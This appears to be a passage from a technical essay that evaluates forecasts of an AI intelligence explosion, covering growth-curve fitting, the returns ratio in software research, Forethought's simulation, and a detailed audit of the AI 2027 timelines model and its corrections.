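The formula did rather well for three decades. A statistician who tested it in 1990 on all the data since its publication would have found it only 6% too low. But the decline in birth rates described earlier had already changed the mechanism, and the population's growth rate had been falling since the 1960s. By 1990 the formula required growth of 2.7% a year, while the actual rate was about 1.8%. The failure was visible in the growth rate many years before it was visible in the population, which changes slowly because it is the sum of all past growth.

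Von Foerster and colleagues' algebra was correct. Their formula assumes that more people and better technology will always lead to faster population growth, and no test on earlier data could have shown that this would stop. Modelers of AI progress can check for a similar change by tracking the doubling time directly and asking whether each link in the feedback loop still works as it did when the data was collected.

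### Ten thousand years of economic data

The longest records people cite as evidence for an intelligence explosion come from economic history. Kremer's finding that population grew faster when there were more people rests on estimates going back to one million BC. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the larger regions were more densely populated and had better technology. Europe, Asia and Africa together ranked highest, and small islands near Tasmania ranked lowest. This comparison doesn't depend on fitting a curve, but it has only a handful of data points.

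In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of the world's economic output since 10,000 BC. The model allowed growth to slow down, stay exponential or speed up, and the best fit was a path that accelerates to infinity, with a median date of 2047. Roodman took the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and that another acceleration is possible, though he didn't expect output to become infinite.

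In an essay from the same year, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel objected that the early figures are little more than guesses. Kremer's figures put the world's population at 4 million in 10,000 BC and 5 million in 5000 BC, which implies growth of about 0.0045% a year. If the first figure should have been 2 million, the rate becomes 0.018%, four times as high. An error of a factor of two, which is easily possible for such an early date, can therefore hide a period of acceleration or create a false one. Garfinkel examined several other sets of historical and archaeological data. He concluded that growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that there was very little support for a smooth acceleration over the thousands of years before it.

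The forecast depends on how one interprets the early data. If the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy until about 1970, the slowdown since then looks like an interruption, and the old pattern might resume once AI workers make up for the fall in birth rates. If the economy instead jumped from one roughly exponential phase to another, as the economist Robin Hanson proposed, the record contains only two or three jumps, too few to predict the next one from. Erdil and Besiroglu call the dispute over the early data reasonable, but think that a model of gradual acceleration still captures the main features of the record.

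The disagreement is about ancient population figures, which are poorly known because nobody took censuses, and better statistics can't supply the missing data. A modeller can argue for an explosion from the mechanism in Kremer's model without relying on its fit to ancient data. The argument then depends on whether AI labour can do what extra people did, which the earlier checks address.

### Kurzweil's chart of milestones

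In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil plotted milestones in evolution and technology, from the first living cells to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. Kurzweil presented this as evidence that evolution and technology accelerate. Critics replied that such a chart would show a straight line for any history.

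Let T be the number of years between a milestone and the present, and G the number of years between that milestone and the next. The next milestone also came before the present, so G can't be larger than T. This keeps every point below the diagonal but doesn't force the points into a sloping line, so the charge is false as stated. If a milestone occurred every 100 million years, for example, all the gaps would be equal and the points would form a horizontal line.

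It becomes nearly true under the weak condition that the milestones are spread roughly evenly across the logarithmic scale of T. Suppose T spans ten factors of ten, and a list has about three milestones in each, placed at random. Then G is between 4% and 90% of T for nine milestones out of ten. This wide scatter looks narrow on a chart where T varies by a factor of ten billion. The logarithms of G and T have an expected correlation of about 0.99, and the line slopes upward at 45 degrees. The chart would look impressive even though the milestones follow no pattern beyond their even spread.

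People who list important events tend to produce this spread because they know more about recent events and divide them more finely. A list might count the telephone, the radio and the computer as three events within about a century, but the origin of complex cells as one. Kurzweil answered complaints about his selection by plotting lists from 15 other sources, whose events also fell near a straight line. This answers the suspicion that he chose events to fit the line, but not the objection about recent events, since all the lists were made by people looking back from roughly the same date.

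The chart also provides no evidence of a singularity in 2045, the year Kurzweil predicted. If the gaps are proportional to T, the time before the present, the milestones converge on the present, where T is zero. Someone who drew the chart in 1900 from a similar list would have seen them converge on 1900. If the milestones converged on 2045, the gaps in a chart drawn in 2005 would be proportional to T + 40. The line would flatten out for events less than about 40 years old, and the gap after a milestone ten years ago would be five times as long as the straight line implies.

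The error is to assume, without saying so, that the lists sample the past evenly. Rejecting the chart doesn't settle whether technology has accelerated. A measurement that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of events, such as the price of a calculation, is better evidence.

### How to fit a growth curve

Most of these mistakes would show up if the modeller took the following steps before announcing a result.

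1. Choose the measure first, and work out what an infinite value of it would mean. If it would only mean perfect scores on a fixed set of tasks, don't use the asymptote as a forecast.
2. Choose one measure of error, and use it both to fit and to compare all the curves. For a quantity that grows by factors, errors in the logarithm are usually the best choice.
3. Fit several kinds of curve. At a minimum these should include an exponential, an exponential whose rate changes once, a double exponential, a hyperbola and an S-curve. A curve with more adjustable numbers will fit better for that reason alone, so allow for this.
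4. Fit the curves again without the most recent data, and see which ones predict it. The period left out should be about as long as the forecast. Otherwise the test covers an easier problem.
5. Publish the forecasts of every curve that passes, along with the data and code.

The data also have to cover enough time. Epoch AI illustrates this with GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Converting that to a yearly rate gives 5^12, a more than 240-million-fold efficiency gain per year. The multiplication is right, but two models from different companies provide almost no evidence of a yearly trend.

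### How far ahead the data can reach

The table compares total growth under two hypothetical trends. In one, the time horizon doubles every 131 days. In the other, the first doubling also takes 131 days, but each later doubling takes 5% less time than the one before.

| Time from now | Constant doubling time | Doubling time falls 5% each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.9-fold | 7.6-fold |
| 3 years | 330-fold | 1,500-fold |
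| 5 years | 16,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| 7.2 years | 1 million-fold | infinite |

After a year the two curves differ by about 10%. The interval for the successor to Claude Opus 4.5 spanned more than a factor of 12, so even a year of new measurements at that precision wouldn't be enough to distinguish them. The choice of curve therefore hardly matters for a one-year forecast, and the recent doubling time is a reasonable guide as long as the measure keeps working. For a five-year forecast, the choice changes the result by a factor of about 650, and the past horizons can't justify either curve. Direct evidence about the loop would be more useful, such as evidence on whether AI is shortening the time between generations or whether progress continues when training runs stop growing.

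## Separating the long-run condition from what happens in the first years

The choice of curve hardly matters for a one-year forecast, and much the same is true of the returns ratio r. Whether r is above 1 determines how the growth rate behaves as software efficiency, A, rises without limit, but forecasts are usually about the first few doublings. Tadepalli's definition counts an explosion only if the growth rate keeps rising as A goes to infinity, so a temporary acceleration doesn't qualify.

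When r is below 1, progress eventually fades, but it can be very fast when it starts to fade, and the fading can take years. Chan and colleagues write that progress fades in this case, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the equivalent case as "fizzling out". Both are right about the long run, but wording like this makes it easy to read "r below 1" as "nothing much happens" and "r above 1" as "explosion soon". People still tend to read r this way, and when they do, they are assuming without saying so that the long run arrives quickly.

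### Ten doublings on either side of 1

Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every year, and full automation suddenly makes research ten times faster. The next doubling then takes 1.2 months. In the research equation with AI labour, each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Take β = 1, so r = λ, and for simplicity assume each doubling keeps its starting pace.

With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as long as the last. Ten doublings take about 24 months, when they would have taken ten years without automation. With r = 1.2, each takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. Ten doublings take 7 months, and the whole infinite series adds up to 9.3 months, where the asymptote is. (If the pace changes continuously within each doubling, the ten take 26 and 6.5 months.)

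| Doublings | Gain in A | No automation | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 12 months | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 8-fold | 36 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 60 | 8.1 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 120 | 24 | 12 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 1 million-fold | 240 | 121 | 24 | 8.7 |

The three automated columns differ by only a month after three doublings, but by more than nine years after twenty. Even at r = 0.8, no doubling takes longer than the old pace of one year until the eighteenth, which starts about six and a half years after automation. By then A has risen 131,000-fold, compared with 86-fold if it had kept doubling yearly.

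An r above 1 doesn't guarantee fast progress either. If automation only doubles the pace of research, ten doublings at r = 1.2 take 35 months, longer than at r = 0.8 with the tenfold speed-up. At r = 1.05 and a doubled pace, the model takes almost 15 years to reach its asymptote.

The gap narrows when β is 0.5. With the tenfold speed-up, ten doublings then take 17 months at r = 0.8 and 9 months at r = 1.2. The r = 1.2 column leaves out the minimum length of a round. Its tenth doubling takes ten days, which is hard to reconcile with training runs that last months.

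### Spurts that end

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at the central estimates for AI software and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years. With their average values of λ and β, this requires A to rise about 370-fold. The calculation is fine as a conditional statement, but r could fall a long way during such a large gain.

Now suppose the example starts again at r = 1.2 with the tenfold speed-up, but r drops by 0.06 with each doubling and reaches zero after 20 doublings. It drops because improvements get harder to find at an increasing rate. λ stays at 1.2, so the fall in r comes entirely from β.

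| Doublings completed | Month | r | Length of next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.2 months |
| 4 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.72 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.60 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 20 | 0.48 | 11 |
| 13 | 31 | 0.42 | 27 |

Progress accelerates for only four months, and there is no longer an asymptote. But A still rises a thousandfold in the first year, and more than 8,000-fold before progress falls below its pre-automation rate. A loop with a constant r of 0.8 would catch up only around the fourteenth doubling, after four years.

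Growth spurts like this can also happen when a part of the software that AI can't improve holds back the rest, as described earlier. Cunningham and colleagues give low ceilings on improvement as another cause. If the code that runs calculations on the chips already uses 50% of their capacity, AI can at most double that code's efficiency. Rapid early gains on the code would be little evidence of how long the gains could last.

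Measurements during a spurt may look exactly like the start of an explosion, because they cover only the levels of A reached so far. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord suggests also tracking whether the returns are rising or falling. That would help in the table, where r is falling from the first month even though progress is still accelerating.

### A model of how fast and how far

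Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, forecasts the period of rapid progress itself. Its simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and it holds computing power fixed from then on. In each round, the simulation doubles the level of software, adds the time this took, calculates the next doubling time from r, and lowers r by a constant amount, set so that r reaches zero when software hits its limits.

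Three parameters affect the results most. The first is the *initial speed-up*, which is how much faster software improves right after automation. Five AI researchers in a survey guessed between 2 and 20 times for AI progress as a whole, which corresponds to about 10 times for software. When asked about separate sources of speed-up, they gave answers that implied 28 times. A calculation from the research equation gives 15. Forethought chose a cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI will already have made some of the easy improvements.

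The *returns* are r after allowing for labour's share of research, which is one half in the model. Forethought starts from an estimate for computer vision and adjusts it five times.

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Measured for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes each AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
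| Researchers can't exploit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before automation arrives | 1.2 |

The first adjustment doubles the figure, based on small experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, the final figure would be about 0.6. In the simulation, r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, and it starts above 1 in 58% of runs.

The *distance to the limits* is how much more efficient software could still become. Forethought guesses that training the first such AI will take about 10^28 arithmetic operations, against about 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning, and allows two to six factors of ten for this gap. It then adds possible improvements on human learning, such as better data, which might raise efficiency 3 to 300 times. Multiplied together, these improvements give 4 to 14 factors of ten, but Forethought lowers the upper end to 10 because some gains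 may overlap. The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. A fourth parameter, for duplicated effort, matters less.

The table gives the simulated chances of various amounts of AI progress in a year or in four months. The amounts are measured in years of progress at the recent pace. Half of that progress came from software, so fitting three years of it into one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. The "speed-up alone" columns show the chances if the pace stayed at its initial level, with no feedback and no limits.

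| Progress | One year | One year, speed-up alone | Four months | Four months, speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 60% | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 17% | 12% | 0% |

Without feedback, the assumed range for the initial speed-up would give almost the same one-year results. Feedback makes some simulated years faster and others slower, and the two effects roughly cancel. At the median values, r falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limits, and by then feedback has raised the pace by less than a third. The four-month results do depend on feedback, because ten years of progress in four months would need a 60-fold pace, far above the largest initial speed-up in the range.

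Forethought also ran two variants. In the first, companies use part of each gain to shorten their training runs, and the results barely change. The derivation wrongly treats an exponent as positive when progress accelerates, but the final formula uses the absolute value, which corrects the sign. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, mainly because this variant starts with a higher r and more distant limits.

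These percentages look much more precise than the guesses behind them. Forethought puts fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm at 3 to 30 times, but nothing in the paper rules out 300 or 3 million. Extending the top of the range for gains beyond human learning from 10 to 16 factors of ten adds roughly ten percentage points to the chance of ten years' progress in one year, but hardly changes the chance of three years' progress. So the objection to this precision is strongest for the extreme results. The problem is uncertain inputs rather than faulty mathematics, and Forethought acknowledges this, warning of "garbage in, garbage out" and asking readers to trust at most one significant figure. The simulation can still show which guesses matter, and the most important one for a one-year forecast seems to be the initial speed-up.

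### Central values and averages near the threshold

Forethought was right to simulate a range of values for r, because a modeller who uses only the central estimate can end up forecasting one of the least likely outcomes.

Return to the tenfold speed-up with β = 1, and suppose a ceiling stops A after 40 doublings, roughly a trillionfold gain. After two years, A has doubled this many times:

| r | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.06 or more |
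|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings in two years | 8 | 10 | 13 | 20 | 33 | 40 |

If r is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3, there is a one-third chance of 8 to 13 doublings, a 40% chance that A has already hit the ceiling, and a 27% chance of something in between. The outcomes cluster at the two ends, and the forecast from the central value of r, 20 doublings, falls between the clusters. Two scenarios, each with a probability, would describe these outcomes better than any single number.

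Using central values can also put a model on the wrong side of the threshold when it has more than one condition. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion requires two returns to be above 1 in the same draw. Their medians are 1.07 and 2.01, but the lower of the two in each draw has a median of 0.99, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 2.21, so 49% of the draws produce an explosion.

He adds that the difference between 0.99 and 1.07 isn't meaningful given the data. But counting explosions puts nearly identical paths in opposite categories. In the ten-doublings example, the doublings take 12.4 months at r = 0.99 and 11.6 months at r = 1.01. Only the second path counts as an explosion, and its asymptote is more than 14 years away.

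Averages cause a different problem. Suppose that in 999 of 1,000 simulated runs, A starts at 1 and doubles yearly, reaching 16 after four years. In the remaining run, A has reached infinity by then, so the average across all the runs is infinite. Capping that run at a trillion gives an average of about a billion, but this figure depends almost entirely on the modeller's choice of cap. It is wrong to present it as the expected level of A, because the model has no finite average.

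Taking logarithms before averaging doesn't help, because the logarithm of infinity is also infinite. Li and colleagues point out that in their model, where improvements arrive at random times, the average of log A is infinite at any date by which a blow-up has some chance of having happened. With r above 1, this is true of every date after the start, because a run of very short waits between improvements is always possible.

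The average date of the blow-up can also be infinite, even if a blow-up is certain. Suppose r is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 1.4, again with β = 1 and the tenfold speed-up. The median time to the asymptote is 9.3 months, as in the r = 1.2 example. But the wait is enormous when r is very close to 1, and such values are likely enough to make the average infinite. Waits of 10 to 100 years add ten months to the average, waits of 100 to 1,000 years add another ten, and so on forever. Li and colleagues prove that the average is infinite whenever values of r just above the threshold are about as plausible as their neighbours.

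Medians and percentiles avoid both problems. Roodman (2026), for example, gives 2047 as the median date for an explosion in world output. But if 20% of runs have blown up by some date, the 90th percentile of A on that date is still infinite, even though the median is finite. It is usually clearer to report percentiles of the date on which A reaches a finite level, such as a thousandfold gain, together with the share of runs that never reach it.

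### What can be said without knowing which side of 1

In its earlier paper on whether automation would cause an explosion, Forethought gave a range of about 0.5 to 2 for r with fixed hardware. With the tenfold speed-up and β = 1, an eightfold gain in A takes 5.3 months at the bottom of that range and 2.1 months at the top. Without automation it would take three years. So if automation makes research ten times faster, the first eightfold gain comes within half a year whether the loop eventually explodes or fades.

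At this stage, the size of the speed-up matters more than r. Forethought's range of 2 to 32 for the speed-up changes the time for any given gain by a factor of 16, while the range for r changes the time for an eightfold gain by a factor of 2.5. For a thousandfold gain, r matters more, because the time varies from 2.4 months to seven and a half years depending on r. A smaller β would reduce the effect of r on both times.

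The speed-up is also much easier to observe than the long-run condition. In Li and colleagues' model, with the 10% improvements described earlier, someone who saw every improvement and knew the initial rate would need about 29 improvements to tell an accelerating loop from a steady exponential with a 5% chance of error either way. By then A would have risen 16-fold, and on average 11 of the 17 months before the blow-up would have passed. Under the same assumptions, three improvements are enough to detect a tenfold jump in the pace.

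## A full check of one model: the AI 2027 timelines forecast

The timelines forecast behind *AI 2027* is the best-documented model on which to run all of the checks. Its makers published their code, a critic examined it in detail, and they answered him at length.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They published several forecasts alongside it to show why they thought 2027 was plausible. In the timelines forecast, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimate when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, meaning AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

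In the story, this AI arrives in March 2027. A note now on the AI Futures Project's website explains that 2027 was the most likely single year and that the medians were later. The group's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives Kokotajlo's median at the time as 2028 and Lifland's as 2030. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year can come well before the median.

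### How the model works

The forecast has two methods. Most of the dispute is about the simpler one, which extends METR's time horizon, here the length of task that an AI completes 80% of the time. It has four steps:

1. Start with a horizon of 15 minutes, and choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland chose 10 years.
2. Calculate how long the horizon would take to get there if research continued at its 2024 pace. In 45% of simulated runs, every doubling takes equally long. In another 45%, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and in the remaining 10% growth slows down.
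3. Add some months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough.
4. Shorten the total, because AI speeds up research along the way.

The program repeats this many times with inputs drawn from ranges, and reports how often each date comes up.

### What "10% less time" implies

The write-up described the accelerating curve only in words. In June 2025 the computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out its equation. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, n doublings take

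4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

As n increases, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Solving for the horizon after t months gives

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent p of about 1.15. If growth starts in April 2025, the asymptote is in January 2029, and for 2030 the formula returns a complex number. In general, the horizon becomes infinite after a time equal to the first doubling time divided by the fractional reduction per doubling. That time doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the threshold for a superhuman coder.

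The simulation stops at the threshold, so it never uses the infinite part of the curve, but the asymptote affects the results long before the curve becomes infinite. The table gives the months of progress needed at the 2024 pace, before AI speeds up research, counting 167 working hours as a month of work.

| Reduction per doubling | To 1.5 months of work | To 10 years of work | To infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
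| none | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |
| 20% | 20 | 22 | 22.5 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. With constant doubling times, this difference moves the forecast date by 28 months, but with the 10% reduction it moves it by only eight. The two forecasters disagreed widely about what a superhuman coder requires, and in nearly half of the runs the choice of curve removed most of the effect of that disagreement on the date. The write-up didn't mention this consequence, so it counts as an unstated assumption.

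titotal's main complaint about the 10% is that the April model gave it no uncertainty and no justification. It is a poorly known number that the model treats as exact, and the rows of the table show how much depends on it. The first doubling time did have a range, from 2.5 to 9 months, which by itself moves the asymptote anywhere from month 25 to month 90. Lifland gave the 10% a range too in an update dated May 2025. titotal also objected that every run started at exactly 15 minutes. The AI Futures Project replied that this hardly matters, which is correct. Halving the starting horizon delays Jurkovic's threshold by 1.6 months in the accelerating runs and 4.5 months in the constant ones.

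### The test that began at 15 nanoseconds

A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. According to titotal, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035, because in runs with constant doubling times the 36 extra doublings take more than 13 years. In the accelerating runs, at the central values, the extra doublings delay Jurkovic's threshold by only 15 months, so an AI that could do essentially nothing would become a superhuman coder in under four years.

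The AI Futures Project answers that the test changed one input when it should have changed two. If doublings get easier as the horizon grows, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds should start with a much longer doubling time. Extending the curve backwards gives a first doubling time of about 16 years, and the horizon would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

This is a good defence of the curve. However, the code ties the 4.5 months and the 10% to the simulation's start date, not to the horizon on that date. This unstated assumption is harmless as long as the starting horizon and the doubling time come from the same moment. The test shows that in the accelerating runs, the two numbers describing the trend matter far more than what AI could do in 2025, but it doesn't refute the forecast.

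### The research speed-up

The fourth step contained a wrong derivation. The model multiplies the pace of software progress by a factor that rises from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 (Lifland's median) when the superhuman coder arrives. It then averages this factor with 1, the factor for computing power, which AI doesn't speed up in the model. In the code, the software factor grew by a constant percentage for each month's worth of progress.

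titotal ran the formula backwards. Before 2025 the factor drops below 1, and in 2022 total progress comes out at about 0.6 of the reference speed. Progress in 2025 would then have been about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic himself had estimated that AI tools sped up software progress by 3–30%. A factor below 1 also makes no sense, because it compares research that uses AI with research that doesn't.

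Lifland had meant the gain above 1 to grow by a constant percentage, from 0.1 to 7.5. The two versions agree at both ends but not in between. Halfway through, the code gives

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

and the intended formula gives

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

So the program greatly overestimated how much AI would help in the middle years. Suppose reaching the superhuman coder would take 60 months at the 2024 pace of progress. Integrating the two formulas gives 31 months with the bug and 39 without it. The AI Futures Project found that fixing the bug in the full simulation makes the median date nine months later. It acknowledged the error, paid titotal $500 and admitted that it hadn't run the model backwards before publishing.

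### The published graph and the data

The best-known graph of the forecast shows past time horizons and a curve that rises steeply through 2027. titotal noticed that the caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling, while the model used 10%, and that the curve did not come from the model's code. Lifland confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough idea of the model.

The group later found another error. The plotting code had applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the horizon instead of doublings of the horizon itself. In the first version of the graph, that logarithm follows, up to scaling, e^(0.395 t^1.15), which is finite at every date. So the published curve has no asymptote, although the model's accelerating curve does.

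The errors here were a wrong derivation and a label that led people to test the wrong curve. Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo both cited new AI systems that matched that curve as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was too early to tell. The AI Futures Project apologised for the error but fairly points out that the published curve was higher for 2025 than a typical run of the model, so comparing the new results with the real model would have made them look like stronger evidence for early dates.

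titotal also fitted curves to METR's 11 data points directly. The accelerating curve fits well with a first doubling of 4.6 months and a reduction of 8.4%, which is surprisingly close to the numbers that the forecasters had guessed. A second curve, in which the logarithm of the horizon is a quadratic function of time, fits about equally well. By 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon, and the second gives one of a few months. Nobody has made a mistake here, because the data can't distinguish the two. titotal drew six curves in all, without endorsing any of them.

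| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| April 2025 model with Jurkovic's medians | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve with a ceiling at 10 hours | never | never |

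The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fit on its own blog. By August 2026 the mid-2026 dates had passed, and the group still expected coding to be fully automated later.

### The method the forecasters preferred

Lifland and Jurkovic trust their second method more. It estimates when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR, and then adds the time needed to close several gaps between that benchmark and real work.

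The write-up fits an S-curve to past RE-Bench scores, with a ceiling that the forecasters chose. titotal found that the simulation uses dates each forecaster entered by hand and never uses the fit. Jurkovic's most likely date falls outside the fitted curve's 80% range. The forecasters say that the fit informed their guesses, and they have since made this clearer. The dates are uncertain estimates, but a reader could easily have taken them for the output of a statistical model.

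A second fault is that the method shortens doubling times even in runs that are supposed to hold them constant. In every run, it lowers the doubling time from 4.5 to about 3 months by the time AI matches the best RE-Bench score, partly to reflect acceleration from feedback loops. This is a wrong derivation because it contradicts the model's own premises. The AI Futures Project agrees that this wasn't ideal, but thinks the effect was small because horizons played a minor part in this method. It dropped RE-Bench from its later models.

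### Why the authors expect horizons to accelerate

One of the April write-up's short arguments for the accelerating curve supports the opposite conclusion. The argument was that companies now release AI systems sooner after training them. Suppose one system comes out seven months after its training ends, and a second comes out two years after the first, but only one month after its own training ends. Their training ended 30 months apart, but their releases were only 24 months apart, so the release dates make progress look faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

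The group now relies on two other arguments, and says it should have given acceleration a probability above 45%. The first is that an AI far better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing power and research, the horizon must reach infinity at some finite point, which exponential growth never does.

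titotal finds an infinite horizon absurd, since it suggests a task that would take a person forever. The AI Futures Project replies that the AI only has to succeed at whatever tasks people can do. It imagines human coders sped up a hundredfold, who can make 100 independent attempts in the time allowed and can recognise a success. If each attempt has a 2% chance, at least one succeeds 87% of the time, which is above the 80% that the measure requires. This depends on the attempts being independent, and a coder who misunderstands a task once may well misunderstand it a hundred times. Still, the reply seems right that an infinite horizon is possible.

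The second argument is that longer tasks depend more on general skills. An AI going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly needs more specialised knowledge, which differs from task to task. To go from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks, it mostly needs to get better at planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. Those skills are much the same in every long project, so an AI that improves at them should improve at all long tasks together.

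Both arguments support acceleration at some point, but neither shows that it had begun at 15 minutes. The group concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the asymptote, though it doesn't expect this. Lifland's intuition is that substantial acceleration starts between weeks and months of work. He also estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without checking what his answers implied, and those estimates suggested that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons.

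The dates depend heavily on when the acceleration starts. Suppose the doubling time stays at 4.5 months until the horizon reaches a 40-hour week, and only then starts falling by 10% per doubling. Jurkovic's threshold then takes 44 months of progress instead of 29, and Lifland's takes 60 instead of 37. The May 2025 update let acceleration start later in most runs. titotal found this change hard to justify, but the argument about skills gives a reason for it.

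### What the corrections changed

Lifland and his colleagues also fixed problems raised by another critic, Peter Johnson, whom they paid $500 as well, and made a few smaller improvements of their own. With all these changes and Lifland's inputs, the simpler method's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

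The 27-month shift in the median makes the original forecast look badly wrong, but a 30% chance by the end of 2027 still supports the group's claim that the year was plausible. titotal's broader objection still applies after the fixes, because the corrected program depends on guesses about the curve and the threshold. The AI Futures Project answers that the alternative to a rough model is intuition alone, and that people who choose a career or write a law have to assume some date anyway.

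Finding an error in a forecast is no reason to assume that the corrected date will be later. The group took many of its modelling choices from an earlier takeoff model by Tom Davidson, and Kokotajlo reports that some of that model's key parameters were far off. Fixing them moved the model's median for transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) from about 2040 to about 2030. Kokotajlo also describes a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI that put the computing power needed to run such an AI at 8 to 10 factors of ten above GPT-4's. He considered that far too high, and a lower figure would make the predicted date earlier. Both cases involve poorly known numbers rather than faulty derivations, but a ten-year shift is larger than any that titotal and Johnson found.

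### The forecasts since then

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which, unlike the old model, includes diminishing returns to software research. Its forecast for the full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old model's, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups from AI before that point.

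The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier again, with Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" going from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had also compared events with the AI 2027 story. They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, and later raised this to about 75%.

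In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead stopped relying mainly on time horizons (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*), partly because nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 has a constant doubling time. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This curve is exponential, so it has no vertical asymptote, and raising the threshold from 20 to 32 adds only three and a half months.

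The update also addressed the generation time. The April 2025 simulation advanced one day at a time, and better AI sped up research the next day. The new version requires a training run before most software improvements take effect, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. The AI Futures Project was encouraged that forecasts based on uplift, company revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his inputs.

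In the newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues respond to METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. They calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which is five months ahead of the story in *AI 2027*. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive work before 2028.

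Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, such a large speed-up had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. One of their new estimates uses only the runs of that model that match the 1.7, which gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. This calculation is legitimate, but it relies on a small and extreme set of runs. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, about 1.3 for the overall pace, those are the wrong runs to use. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and they are still investigating why their model didn't predict the speed-up.

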